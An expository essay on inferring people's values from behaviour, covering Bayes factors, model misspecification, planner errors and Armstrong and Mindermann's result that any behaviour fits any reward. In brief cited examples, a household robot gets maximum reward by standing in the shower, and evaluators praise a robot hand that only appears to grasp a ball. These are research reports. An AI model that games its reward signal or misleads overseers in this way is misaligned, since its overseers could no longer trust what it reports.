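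Both hypotheses predict the 98 ordinary mornings equally well. The two refusals had a probability of 0.1 each under generosity and 0.5 each under approval, so the Bayes factor is 25 to 1 for approval. Neither hypothesis has a free parameter, so cross-validation gives the same result, a log score difference of ln 25, or about 3.2. But all of that difference comes from two mornings, so a researcher who follows the advice of Vehtari and colleagues would give it a standard error of about 2.3 and conclude that there is no clear winner.

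Both readings are reasonable, but for different questions. If the coming year is like the last, the hypotheses will give different forecasts on about one morning in fifty, and the choice between them hardly matters. If the donor is about to start a job in another city, the forecasts will differ every day. The Bayes factor is then more useful, because it measures the evidence for each hypothesis without assuming that future mornings will resemble past ones. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation makes this assumption.

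Marginal likelihood has this advantage only when the record contains some evidence about the new circumstances. If the colleague had been there every morning, both methods would have produced a tie.

### How far behaviour constrains behaviour elsewhere

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can conclude in the worst case. The paper is about AI systems, but its results apply to any agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility under its own model of the world. The main results make the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent knows exactly what its actions lead to in the familiar setting, and that the observer sees the utility of every outcome as well as the actions.

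Bellot and colleagues consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients taking another drug that artificially improves their blood pressure. The researchers construct two models of the disease that match the existing records perfectly but disagree about these patients. The table shows each treatment's chance of success.

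| | Existing patients (both models) | New patients (first model) | New patients (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system will prescribe B to the new patients if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. The models can disagree because unrecorded factors, such as fitness, may influence both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery of patients whose blood pressure was already good therefore does not show how patients would recover if a drug improved everyone's blood pressure. Because both models fit the records equally well, neither marginal likelihood nor cross-validation can distinguish between them.

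Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action. Let p be the share of the record in which the new condition already held, and g the amount by which one action outperformed another when it did. In the simplest case, with nothing else to go on, the observer can be sure that the agent will avoid the worse action only if

p × g > 1 − p.

Among existing patients with good blood pressure, treatment B always succeeded and A succeeded half the time, so g is 0.5 and p would have to exceed two-thirds, but it was only 0.4. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the record contains.

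Observers do not see people's utilities. Bellot and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which the system pursues its own idea of a good outcome, which is only correlated with the recorded one. When the observer can see the utility, the record guarantees that the system expects B's chance of success in new patients to be at most 0.4 below A's. If a recorded success counts as a success for the system at least 90 per cent of the time, this limit rises to 0.64. With no assumption about the correlation, it rises to 1, which rules nothing out.

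These are worst cases, and observers usually know more than the theorems assume. The Bayes factor of 25 to 1 for the approval-seeking donor relied on such knowledge, because it assumed that the colleague's absence was the only relevant difference on those two mornings. If the colleague stays at home in heavy rain, the donor may have been hurrying to get dry. Bellot and colleagues show that the range of possible behaviour narrows when observers can rule out some hidden common causes, such as the rain, or when they see the agent in several settings where someone has deliberately changed one of the conditions. A month in which the colleague's employer sends the colleague elsewhere would therefore be more informative about the donor than another year of ordinary mornings.

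## The objection that every hypothesis about a person is wrong

When the hypotheses are about a person, probably none on the observer's list is true, although the earlier objections mostly allow that one might be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will realistically write down a fully accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. A set of hypotheses is *misspecified* if none of them is true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, considers misspecification a worse problem than a poor prior when estimating parameters, because more data reduce the prior's influence but generally cannot correct a misspecified model.

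### What the evidence converges on

If no hypothesis on the list is true, the posterior concentrates on the one whose predictions come closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If g(x) is the real probability of behaviour x, and f(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, then

D(g, f) = Σ g(x) ln[g(x) / f(x)].

The divergence D is the average log score that a forecaster loses per observation by using f instead of the true probabilities. If a person picks the generous option half the time, a hypothesis that puts the chance at 40 per cent has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or 0.020. For a hypothesis with free parameters, D is the divergence at the parameter values that make it smallest. When one hypothesis has a lower divergence than another, each observation raises the log Bayes factor in its favour by the difference between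 their divergences, on average, so with enough data the Bayes factor will exceed any threshold.

The formula contains only probabilities of behaviour, so the closest hypothesis can be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inferring preferences with a wrong model, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but small errors in its account of how the person pursues the goal can reduce its accuracy below 99 per cent.

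Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" hypothesis gives the task a probability of 0.99 each day. The probability of the whole record is then 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. Suppose the "goal" hypothesis has the right goal but a rough planner, and gives a probability of only 0.9 to what the person does each day. The probability of the record is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.000027, and the Bayes factor is about 140 to 1 in favor of the wrong values. If the person completes ten such projects, the Bayes factor exceeds 10²¹ to 1. The hypothesis with the right values is favored only if its planner gives each day's action a probability above about 0.946.

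Steinhardt and Evans consider the reply that someone who understands the goal should also predict details, such as which parts of the task the person takes care over. They answer that better theories do not always predict better. In language modelling, for example, simple models that treated sentences as strings of words had achieved better log scores than models built on grammatical structure. Choosing the wrong hypothesis also matters for later predictions, because the "enjoys boring tasks" hypothesis implies that the person will ignore a shortcut to the goal if one appears.

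### Forty per cent or sixty per cent

A different problem arises when two hypotheses are equally wrong. Suppose a person picks the generous option half the time, and an observer compares a hypothesis that predicts 40 per cent with one that predicts 60 per cent. The Bayes factor may not stay near 1, even though both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.020.

Each generous choice multiplies the odds for the 60 per cent hypothesis by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each selfish choice divides them by 1.5. The log Bayes factor therefore moves up or down by ln 1.5, or 0.405, with equal probability. This is a random walk, whose typical distance from zero after n steps is 0.405 × √n. After 1,000 choices that distance is 12.8, or odds of about 370,000 to 1. For example, 516 generous choices out of 1,000 give odds of 430,000 to 1 for the 60 per cent hypothesis, and 484 give the same odds for the other hypothesis.

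Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed this case using a fair coin and calculated how often one hypothesis gets a posterior probability above 99 per cent. The table gives their results for the larger samples and the same calculation for 100 choices.

| Choices | Typical odds | Records in which one hypothesis exceeds 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 to 1 | 27 per cent |
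| 1,000 | 370,000 to 1 | 73 per cent |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 91 per cent |
| 100,000 | about 10⁵⁶ to 1 | 97 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | about 10¹⁷⁶ to 1 | 99 per cent |

Exact ties in divergence are rare, but near ties cause similar trouble. Yang and Zhu changed the 40 per cent hypothesis to 42 per cent, which makes it slightly less wrong than its rival. Marginal likelihood will eventually favour it, but after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still has a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The chance of this stays above 1 per cent until about 11,600 tosses. The problem does not arise when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, as with 40 and 42 per cent.

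Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why biologists are so often nearly certain about evolutionary trees, even when different analyses support conflicting trees. Every such analysis combines a tree with a simplified model of how DNA changes. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species in which some sites changed faster than others, then analysed it with a model in which all sites change at the same rate. The candidates included the true tree, which was the least wrong option when combined with this model. With 10,000 sites, the analysis nevertheless gave the true tree a probability below 1 per cent in a quarter of the datasets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99 per cent in a sixth of them.

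Inferring values has the same structure. The observer wants to know the reward function, as the biologist wants to know the tree, but has to combine it with a simplified model of how the person plans. If that model is poor, the observer can become nearly certain of a false reward function even when the true one is among the candidates.

The same problem arises beyond the coin example. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, later proved under mild conditions that when two distinct models are equally wrong, the posterior probability of either one tends to 0 or 1, each half the time. If one model is slightly better, the chance that the worse one is favored depends on the size of the better model's average advantage relative to the random variation in the log Bayes factor.

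Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the problem in published research. One study had compared nine versions of a standard model of the economy and given one of them a posterior probability of 99 per cent. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35 per cent of the resampled datasets one version exceeded 99 per cent, but five different versions did so at least once. The economists who ran the original study had kept using the basic version, although their analysis gave it a probability of only 1 per cent. A study of how the brain processes speech had given one region a posterior probability of 100 per cent, after rounding, of being the entry point for sound, but some resampled datasets pointed conclusively to another region.

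Oelrich and colleagues then worked out, for linear regression, what makes the Bayes factor vary so much between samples. It varies more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when they understate how variable the data are. Comparisons of value hypotheses can easily meet all three conditions. "Generous" and "seeks approval" are very different descriptions of a person, each may have parameters the other lacks, and an observer who assumes that people are more consistent than they are will understate how much their behavior varies.

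Misspecification can also inflate the number of motives an observer infers. In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) fitted a mixture of bell curves to the speeds of 4,215 galaxies. The posterior favoured more and more curves as they used more of the data, which is typical when the real distribution is not such a mixture. An observer who describes someone's choices with a list of simple motives could likewise keep adding motives that only compensate for errors in how the others were modelled.

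### When the planner is wrong

In reward inference, an error in the planner usually causes an error in the inferred reward function, because that is the part the observer is free to adjust. Suppose giving is worth 2.2 units more to the donor than walking on, but on half of mornings the donor is too preoccupied to notice the collector. The donor gives on 90 per cent of the other mornings, so the overall chance of a gift is 0.45. An observer who assumes the donor is Boltzmann-rational, with τ at 1, infers a value of ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, and concludes that the donor would slightly rather keep the money.

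Observing more mornings reduces only the stated uncertainty. With 450 gifts in 1,000 mornings, the estimate is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.06. After 10,000 mornings, the standard error is 0.02. Suppose "prefers giving" treats every chance of a gift above one half as equally probable, and "prefers keeping the money" does the same for every chance below it. After 1,000 mornings, the Bayes factor favours "prefers keeping the money" by more than 1,000 to 1. That hypothesis also predicts ordinary mornings correctly, so the observer gets no warning.

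Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of this kind. Someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and an observer of their keystrokes infers that they like resetting passwords.

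They also ran a simulation of procrastination. A person has nine days to write a paper that takes one day of tedious work, and writes it on the last day. An ideal planner would do the work at once or never. One model assumed an ideal planner with an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, this model gave a very high probability to the person caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When the person finally wrote it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole record to noise. A second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the bias that led Alice into the doughnut shop. This model never gave a high probability to the person not caring.

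### Which errors are harmless

Not every error in the planner matters. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which ones do, assuming unlimited data and an observer who finds a reward function that reproduces the behaviour under the assumed planner. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

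| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | None | The ranking cannot be recovered even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong temperature only |

These conditions determine how much of the donor's forgetfulness the observer can ignore. If the donor notices the collector on 80 per cent of mornings, the chance of a gift is 0.72. The observer then infers a value of 0.94 instead of 2.2, which is too low but has the right sign. The sign changes if the donor overlooks the collector on more than 44 per cent of mornings, because walking on is then more common than giving.

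Skalse and Abate also proved that neither of these planners is robust to errors in the discount rate (the rate at which rewards lose value with delay) or in the account of where actions lead. Suppose a person can make an effort with a value of −1 today for a benefit worth 2 in ten days, and discounts rewards by 10 per cent a day. The benefit is worth 0.70 today, so the effort has a net value of −0.30. An observer who knows this net value but assumes a discount of 1 per cent a day will infer that the benefit is worth only 0.77 when it arrives. If the same benefit were available tomorrow, the person would gladly make the effort, but the observer would predict that they wouldn't.

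Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. But their standard is strict, requiring exactly the same best policies. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct conclusions, though they do not prove it.

A small error in the model of how a person chooses can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Hong and colleagues that when actions vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters. Large errors can also arise in a choice between two options. Suppose one option is worth −20 to someone relative to the other, and they never choose it deliberately but press the wrong button once in 1,000 times. A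 Boltzmann model with no allowance for slips would estimate its value as ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9, and would give the same estimate if the true value were −1,000.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most methods also assume a person's policy stays the same throughout the record. But someone who is new to a city, a job or a kind of music changes their behaviour as they find out what they enjoy. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers and comedies equally often for the first 50 films, then picks thrillers 90 per cent of the time. After 100 films, an observer who treats the policy as fixed sees thrillers picked 70 per cent of the time and infers that a thriller is worth 0.85 units more than a comedy, when the true figure is 2.2. After 1,000 films, the estimate rises to 2.0. More data help here because the person eventually behaves as the model assumes.

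Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested this with simulated learners on a grid of 25 squares, two of which carried rewards. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts by a learner, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent. Later attempts were more informative than early ones, but the posterior multiplies the evidence from all of them, so the misleading early attempts still counted. An observer who assumed learning when the policy was fixed did about as badly.

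The observer did not need to know exactly how the learner learned. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that determines how the learner updates its estimates from experience. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any setting from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent, which is far from certainty but five times the starting probability.

Learners can even reveal more about their preferences than experts do. Giles and Chan describe someone choosing between two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows the buttons make no difference, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A learner who gets an apple and then switches buttons probably wanted a banana.

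Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who guesses that this learner's latest choice is the best one will do almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much better one option is than another. For example, someone who has settled on thrillers may like comedies almost as much or may hate them.

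The other kind is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of their own rewards become accurate fast enough. If the observer knows how randomly the person chooses, they can recover the differences between rewards from how often the person chooses each option. So from the same record of choices, the observer can infer either the differences between all the rewards or only the person's favourite option, depending on which kind of learner they assume.

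### Combining predictions and weakening the evidence

One way to answer the objection is to accept that every hypothesis is wrong and change how the observer combines them. *Stacking* gives the hypotheses the weights that make their combined forecast score best on data left out of the fitting. It does not treat the weights as probabilities that each hypothesis is true. When 516 of 1,000 choices are generous, it gives the 60 per cent hypothesis a weight of about 0.58 and the 40 per cent hypothesis 0.42. The combined forecast is then 51.6 per cent, which matches the observed rate even though neither hypothesis does. The ordinary posterior would predict almost exactly 60 per cent.

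However, stacking does not help identify the person's values. A weight of 0.58 does not mean that the person is probably the more generous type, since neither type exists. A helper also could not use these weights to average the two reward functions, because Ramachandran and Amir's proof that averaging is the best policy requires posterior probabilities.

Huggins and Miller propose a different average, called *BayesBag*. They draw new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, calculate the posterior for each, and average the results. For the record with 516 generous choices, this gives the 60 per cent hypothesis a probability of about 84 per cent if each new dataset has 1,000 choices, and about 66 per cent if each has 178. The observer is much less likely to be falsely certain, but still has to choose between the same two hypotheses.

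*Tempering* raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' theorem, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds of 430,000 to 1 fall to 3.7 to 1. But a fixed power only delays the problem, because after 100,000 choices the typical odds are back up to 370,000 to 1. If the power is inversely proportional to the sample size, the odds stay moderate, but then no amount of data can make an observer certain of a true hypothesis.

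Tempering can improve stated uncertainty. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that under misspecification, intervals that should contain the right value 95 per cent of the time may do so at a completely different rate. For the forgetful donor, tempering with a power of 0.1 increases the standard error after 1,000 mornings from 0.06 to 0.20. This makes the observer less sure of the estimate, but the estimate stays near −0.20, which is still wrong.

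A single power may also not suit all the data. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) reports fitting symmetrical bell curves to data from two lopsided clusters. A method closely related to tempering worked well when both clusters were equally lopsided, but when one was more lopsided than the other, the method split the more lopsided one into spurious extra clusters. A planner that describes someone's shopping fairly well and their family life badly would probably cause the same problem.

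Jewson reviews methods that replace the log score, partly because a single surprising observation can dominate it. If a hypothesis gives a probability of one in a million to something the person does once, it loses 13.8 units, more than the typical gap after 1,000 choices in the 40/60 example. Other scores limit this loss and also change which hypothesis counts as closest. But they still measure closeness by behaviour, so they don't necessarily favour hypotheses with more accurate values.

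### Checking fit and adding hypotheses

Choi and colleagues point out that a high posterior probability may mean only that the alternatives are worse. Their method estimates the difference in divergence between hypotheses and the uncertainty of that estimate. In the 40/60 example with 516 generous choices, the difference is 0.013 per choice with a standard error of 0.013, so the data do not show that either hypothesis is closer to the truth. They then recommend the simplest model within a chosen distance of the best.

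This rule works well for deciding how many bell curves to use, but it could mislead an observer trying to infer a person's values. In the 100-day project, the hypothesis with the right goal achieves 92 per cent of its rival's improvement over guessing each day at random. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, both hypotheses would qualify, but the rule would select the simpler one, that the person enjoys boring tasks.

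A *predictive check* tests whether a hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms. The observer simulates data from the fitted hypothesis and compares them with the real record. If the chance of a generous choice were 60 per cent, 1,000 choices would include about 600 generous ones, with a standard deviation of 15. The actual count of 516 is more than five standard deviations away, and even further from what the 40 per cent hypothesis predicts. The check therefore rejects both hypotheses, although the odds favour one over the other by 430,000 to 1. Yang and Zhu mention such checks as a way to judge whether a model is adequate at all.

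Predictive checks do not show what should replace a rejected hypothesis, and they miss errors that don't change the predictions. The wrong hypothesis about the forgetful donor passes a check on the number of gifts because it also predicts 450 in 1,000. If the donor's busy mornings came in runs, a check on the length of the gaps between gifts could reveal that the hypothesis was missing something.

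The most direct remedy is to add better hypotheses. In the 40/60 example, adding a 50 per cent hypothesis solves the problem, because 516 generous choices favour it over the 60 per cent hypothesis by about a million to one. Allowing for hyperbolic discounting also prevented the false conclusion about the procrastinator. Only this reply can add the right values to the list or supply the planner needed to identify them.

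Better models do not always solve the problem, though. Yang and Zhu note that extreme probabilities persist in evolutionary biology even after three decades of work has produced many sophisticated models. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) warns that when a large set of hypotheses is misspecified, a bad one is substantially more likely to score best by chance than when the set includes the truth. Adding many more wrong hypotheses may therefore make the problem worse.

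The observer may not need an exact planner. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study people who judge a machine's behaviour while holding false beliefs about it. In one experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew what the evaluators believed could infer that they valued grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré prove that a model of people's beliefs can replace the true one if it meets two conditions. It must be able to represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows, and the judgements must still determine the values within it.

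Meeting one of these two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A broader set of hypotheses is more likely to include the truth, but it also offers more ways to explain the same behaviour. If the observer adds forgetfulness to the hypotheses about the donor, the set then includes the true explanation, which is a value of 2.2 with half the mornings missed. But the original explanation, a value of −0.20 with no forgetting, gives the same chance of a gift.

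## Value hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

If a forgetful donor and a donor who would slightly rather keep the money both give on 45 per cent of mornings, counting their gifts cannot tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that an observer who has to infer the planner as well as the reward function can explain any behaviour with any reward function.

The analysis makes the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π and how the world responds to each action. A planner p is any rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

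Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the two compatible, meaning that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Compatibility therefore rules out planners that cannot produce π for any reward function, but it rules out no reward function.

Rival explanations of the same behaviour can all be natural, even without a planner that ignores its reward function. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses the first of two buttons every turn. If an outsider presses a third button, the agent switches to the second, and another press by the outsider switches it back. The agent's program contains nothing else, so reading it does not settle which of three explanations is right: the agent wants to press the first button, and the outsider's button overrides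 its will, like coercive brain surgery; it wants to press the second, and the outsider releases it from a tiresome social obligation; or the outsider changes which button it enjoys pressing.

One commenter replied that biology could be used to work out what the agent wanted. If the switch lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, the commenter argued, it was an injury, and the agent wanted to press the first button. But this assumes that creatures want whatever increases their fitness, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as certainly false of people.

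### What acting on the wrong pair could cost

A helper who does not know the reward function might still hope to find a cautious plan that works tolerably for all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show how little caution can achieve. The *regret* of a plan is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best plan's. Whatever plan π the helper follows, there is a reward function for which

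Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R, with rewards from 0 to 1, with its mirror image, 1 − R. Over t steps, a plan's totals under the two add up to t, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. The plan's regrets under R and 1 − R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R, and at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

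Suppose a helper decides on ten occasions whether to send a pound of the donor's money to the charity. The donor values either each pound given at 1 and each pound kept at 0, or each pound given at 0 and each pound kept at 1. A helper who sends seven pounds has a regret of 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. Sending five gives a regret of 5 in both cases, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret. The largest possible regret is 10.

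Everitt and colleagues proved the theorem for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower makes its sensor report the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false readings come from the shower or from baking cakes. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought applying the theorem to human planners took little extra work. The bound also covers only the worst case, in which the helper can rule nothing out. A helper who thinks some reward functions are far more probable than others can expect to do better, so the harder question is whether simplicity can supply those probabilities.

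### Three degenerate pairs

Results of this kind usually disappear when the observer prefers simple hypotheses, because most of the troublesome hypotheses are extremely complicated. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that some troublesome planner–reward pairs are very simple, including three degenerate pairs that they build directly from the policy.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What the donor wants, on this account |
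|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows the policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what they do, forgetting included |
| Reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | To do anything other than what they do |

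The indifferent pair is compatible because its planner always returns the policy. Under the greedy pair, only the policy's own action has a reward of 1, so the planner always picks it. The reversed pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R).

All three pairs predict everything the donor does, but a friend who wanted to help the donor couldn't use any of them. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the donor never makes a mistake, so the friend has nothing to help with. Under the reversed pair, every action is a mistake, so the friend should try to stop whatever the donor is doing.

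### How short their descriptions are

Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. This is true of the compatible pair with the shortest description, so a degenerate pair never needs a description much longer than that one.

To make "much longer" exact, Armstrong and Mindermann list the steps that the conversions require. One applies a planner to a reward function. Others turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, or into the reward function that pays for following it. The rest attach the zero reward or the greedy planner, or put a minus sign before both halves of a pair. All of these are short in ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action found so far. They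 call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the conversions makes the description of any pair more than c bits longer. In such a language,

length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of the shortest compatible pair + c.

The same reasoning applies to the negative of a sensible pair. If (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R). Converting either pair into the other adds at most c bits, so their description lengths differ by at most c. If "wants to give, but forgets when hurried" has a short description, so does the hypothesis that the donor hates giving and has a planner that works against the donor's wishes, except when hurried.

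Both results are proved, but they matter only if c is small, and Armstrong and Mindermann give no figure for it. They call a language reasonable if its c seems intuitively low enough. The reviewer objected that the constant might be large in the submitted version, and asked for upper limits. This objection is serious for a prior based on description length, because such a prior depends on the absolute number of bits. The inequality allows a sensible pair to be up to c bits shorter than the degenerate ones. If c is 100, the prior could favour the sensible pair by about 10³⁰ to 1, even though 100 bits is tiny compared with a full description of how a person behaves.

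So it matters whether the sensible pair is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not, but only as a conjecture. They could hardly prove it, because nobody has formally defined a sensible pair, and they think anyone who had would probably have solved the whole problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely how large a mistake each action is. In the experiments they cite, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A policy need only specify those prices, while a sensible pair also has to imply how far each price was from what the goods were worth to the buyer, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

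They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when researchers argued with them. Any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore depends on the judgement of whoever makes it, which is further information that the policy does not contain. Lastly, people have long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour without finding one.

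The failed search is weak evidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The argument from mistakes is better, but the sizes of someone's mistakes add length only if they don't already follow from the shortest description of the behaviour. They would follow if that description derived the behaviour from the person's real wants and biases. Daniel Kokotajlo and Vanessa Kosoy have both replied that simplicity might still single out the sensible pair.

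### A Bayes factor of exactly 1

The consequence for marginal likelihood does not depend on the conjecture. If two pairs are compatible with the same policy, they give the same probability to every possible record of behaviour:

P(D | p, R) = P(D | π) = P(D | p′, R′).

The Bayes factor between the sensible pair and its negative is exactly 1, whether the observer has seen ten mornings or ten million. The choice between them therefore depends only on the hypothesis prior. An observer who begins by thinking the sensible pair ten times as probable as its negative will always think so. Cross-validation, stacking and predictive checks cannot distinguish the two pairs either.

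Scientists meet such ties elsewhere without worrying about them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever count for or against the angels. But it doesn't matter, since an engineer could use either theory to plot the course of a satellite. Two hypotheses about values can agree on every prediction and still recommend opposite actions to someone who wants to help. (Even the angels would matter to someone who cared about the welfare of angels.)

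A commenter on the essay compares two conclusions a helper could draw about the same person. The person drinks coffee every day, and the helper concludes that they would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it. The person also never touches heroin, and by the same reasoning the helper could conclude that this is a mistake, because after trying heroin the person would behave like someone who wants it. Both conclusions fit everything the person does. Most people would accept the one about coffee and reject the one about heroin, but their reasons would not come from the person's behaviour.

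It would be wrong to infer that behaviour can never change an observer's mind about values. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, explain what a Bayesian can still learn in such cases. Let θ₁ be the unknowns that affect the probability of the data, and θ₂ the ones that don't. Then

P(θ₂ | θ₁, D) = P(θ₂ | θ₁),

so that for anyone who knows θ₁, the data add nothing about θ₂. Here θ₁ is the policy and θ₂ is the choice among the pairs compatible with it. But an observer who doesn't yet know θ₁ can learn about θ₂ indirectly, if the prior connects them.

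Suppose an observer believes that half of all passers-by give on 5 per cent of mornings and the other half on 45 per cent. The observer also believes that 90 per cent of the rare givers would rather keep their money, but only half of the frequent givers would. Before watching a new passer-by, the observer puts the chance that this person would rather keep the money at 70 per cent. After some months in which the person gives on 45 per cent of mornings, that chance falls to 50 per cent, which is a Bayes factor of 2.3 to 1 for "wants to give". More observation cannot raise this factor, and its size depends entirely on what the observer already believed about the two groups.

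Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says that anyone with a proper prior can carry out a Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model, but that the analysis will leave the probabilities of some quantities unchanged.

### Averaging over planners

Someone who cares only about the reward function might try to avoid choosing a planner by averaging over all of them, just as marginal likelihood averages over parameters:

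P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over every planner p.

The sum is undefined without P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

Suppose a donor always gives, and the observer considers only three planners. The donor may do what they want, do the opposite of what they want, or give out of habit regardless of what they want. The last column compares "wants to give" with "wants to keep the money".

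| Does what they want | Does the opposite | Gives regardless | Chance of this policy if they want to give | Chance of this policy if they want to keep the money | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 to 1 for "wants to give" |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 to 1 for "wants to keep" |

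The donor behaves the same way in every row. Only the observer's opinion of planners differs, and that opinion determines which hypothesis the evidence supports and how strongly.

An observer with no opinion about planners might treat them all as equally probable. If four policies are possible, a quarter of all planners turn any given reward function into the donor's policy, so every reward function gets a marginal likelihood of one quarter. Under this prior, behaviour provides no evidence about rewards.

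A prior that favours short planners does little better at telling a reward function R from its negative. A planner p and its negative −p differ only by a minus sign, so if the sign takes at most k bits to describe, their prior probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, so the marginal likelihoods of R and −R, summed over planners, contain the same terms with weights that differ by no more than that factor. The Bayes factor between R and −R therefore cannot exceed 2ᵏ, or 32 to 1 if k is 5, whatever the person does.

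Researchers who report much larger Bayes factors for reward functions have chosen a prior over planners, P(p), often without mentioning it. For example, assuming that someone is Boltzmann-rational with a known temperature gives one planner a probability of 1. Evans and colleagues allowed for temptation, noise and false beliefs, but not for people who systematically pursue the opposite of what they want.

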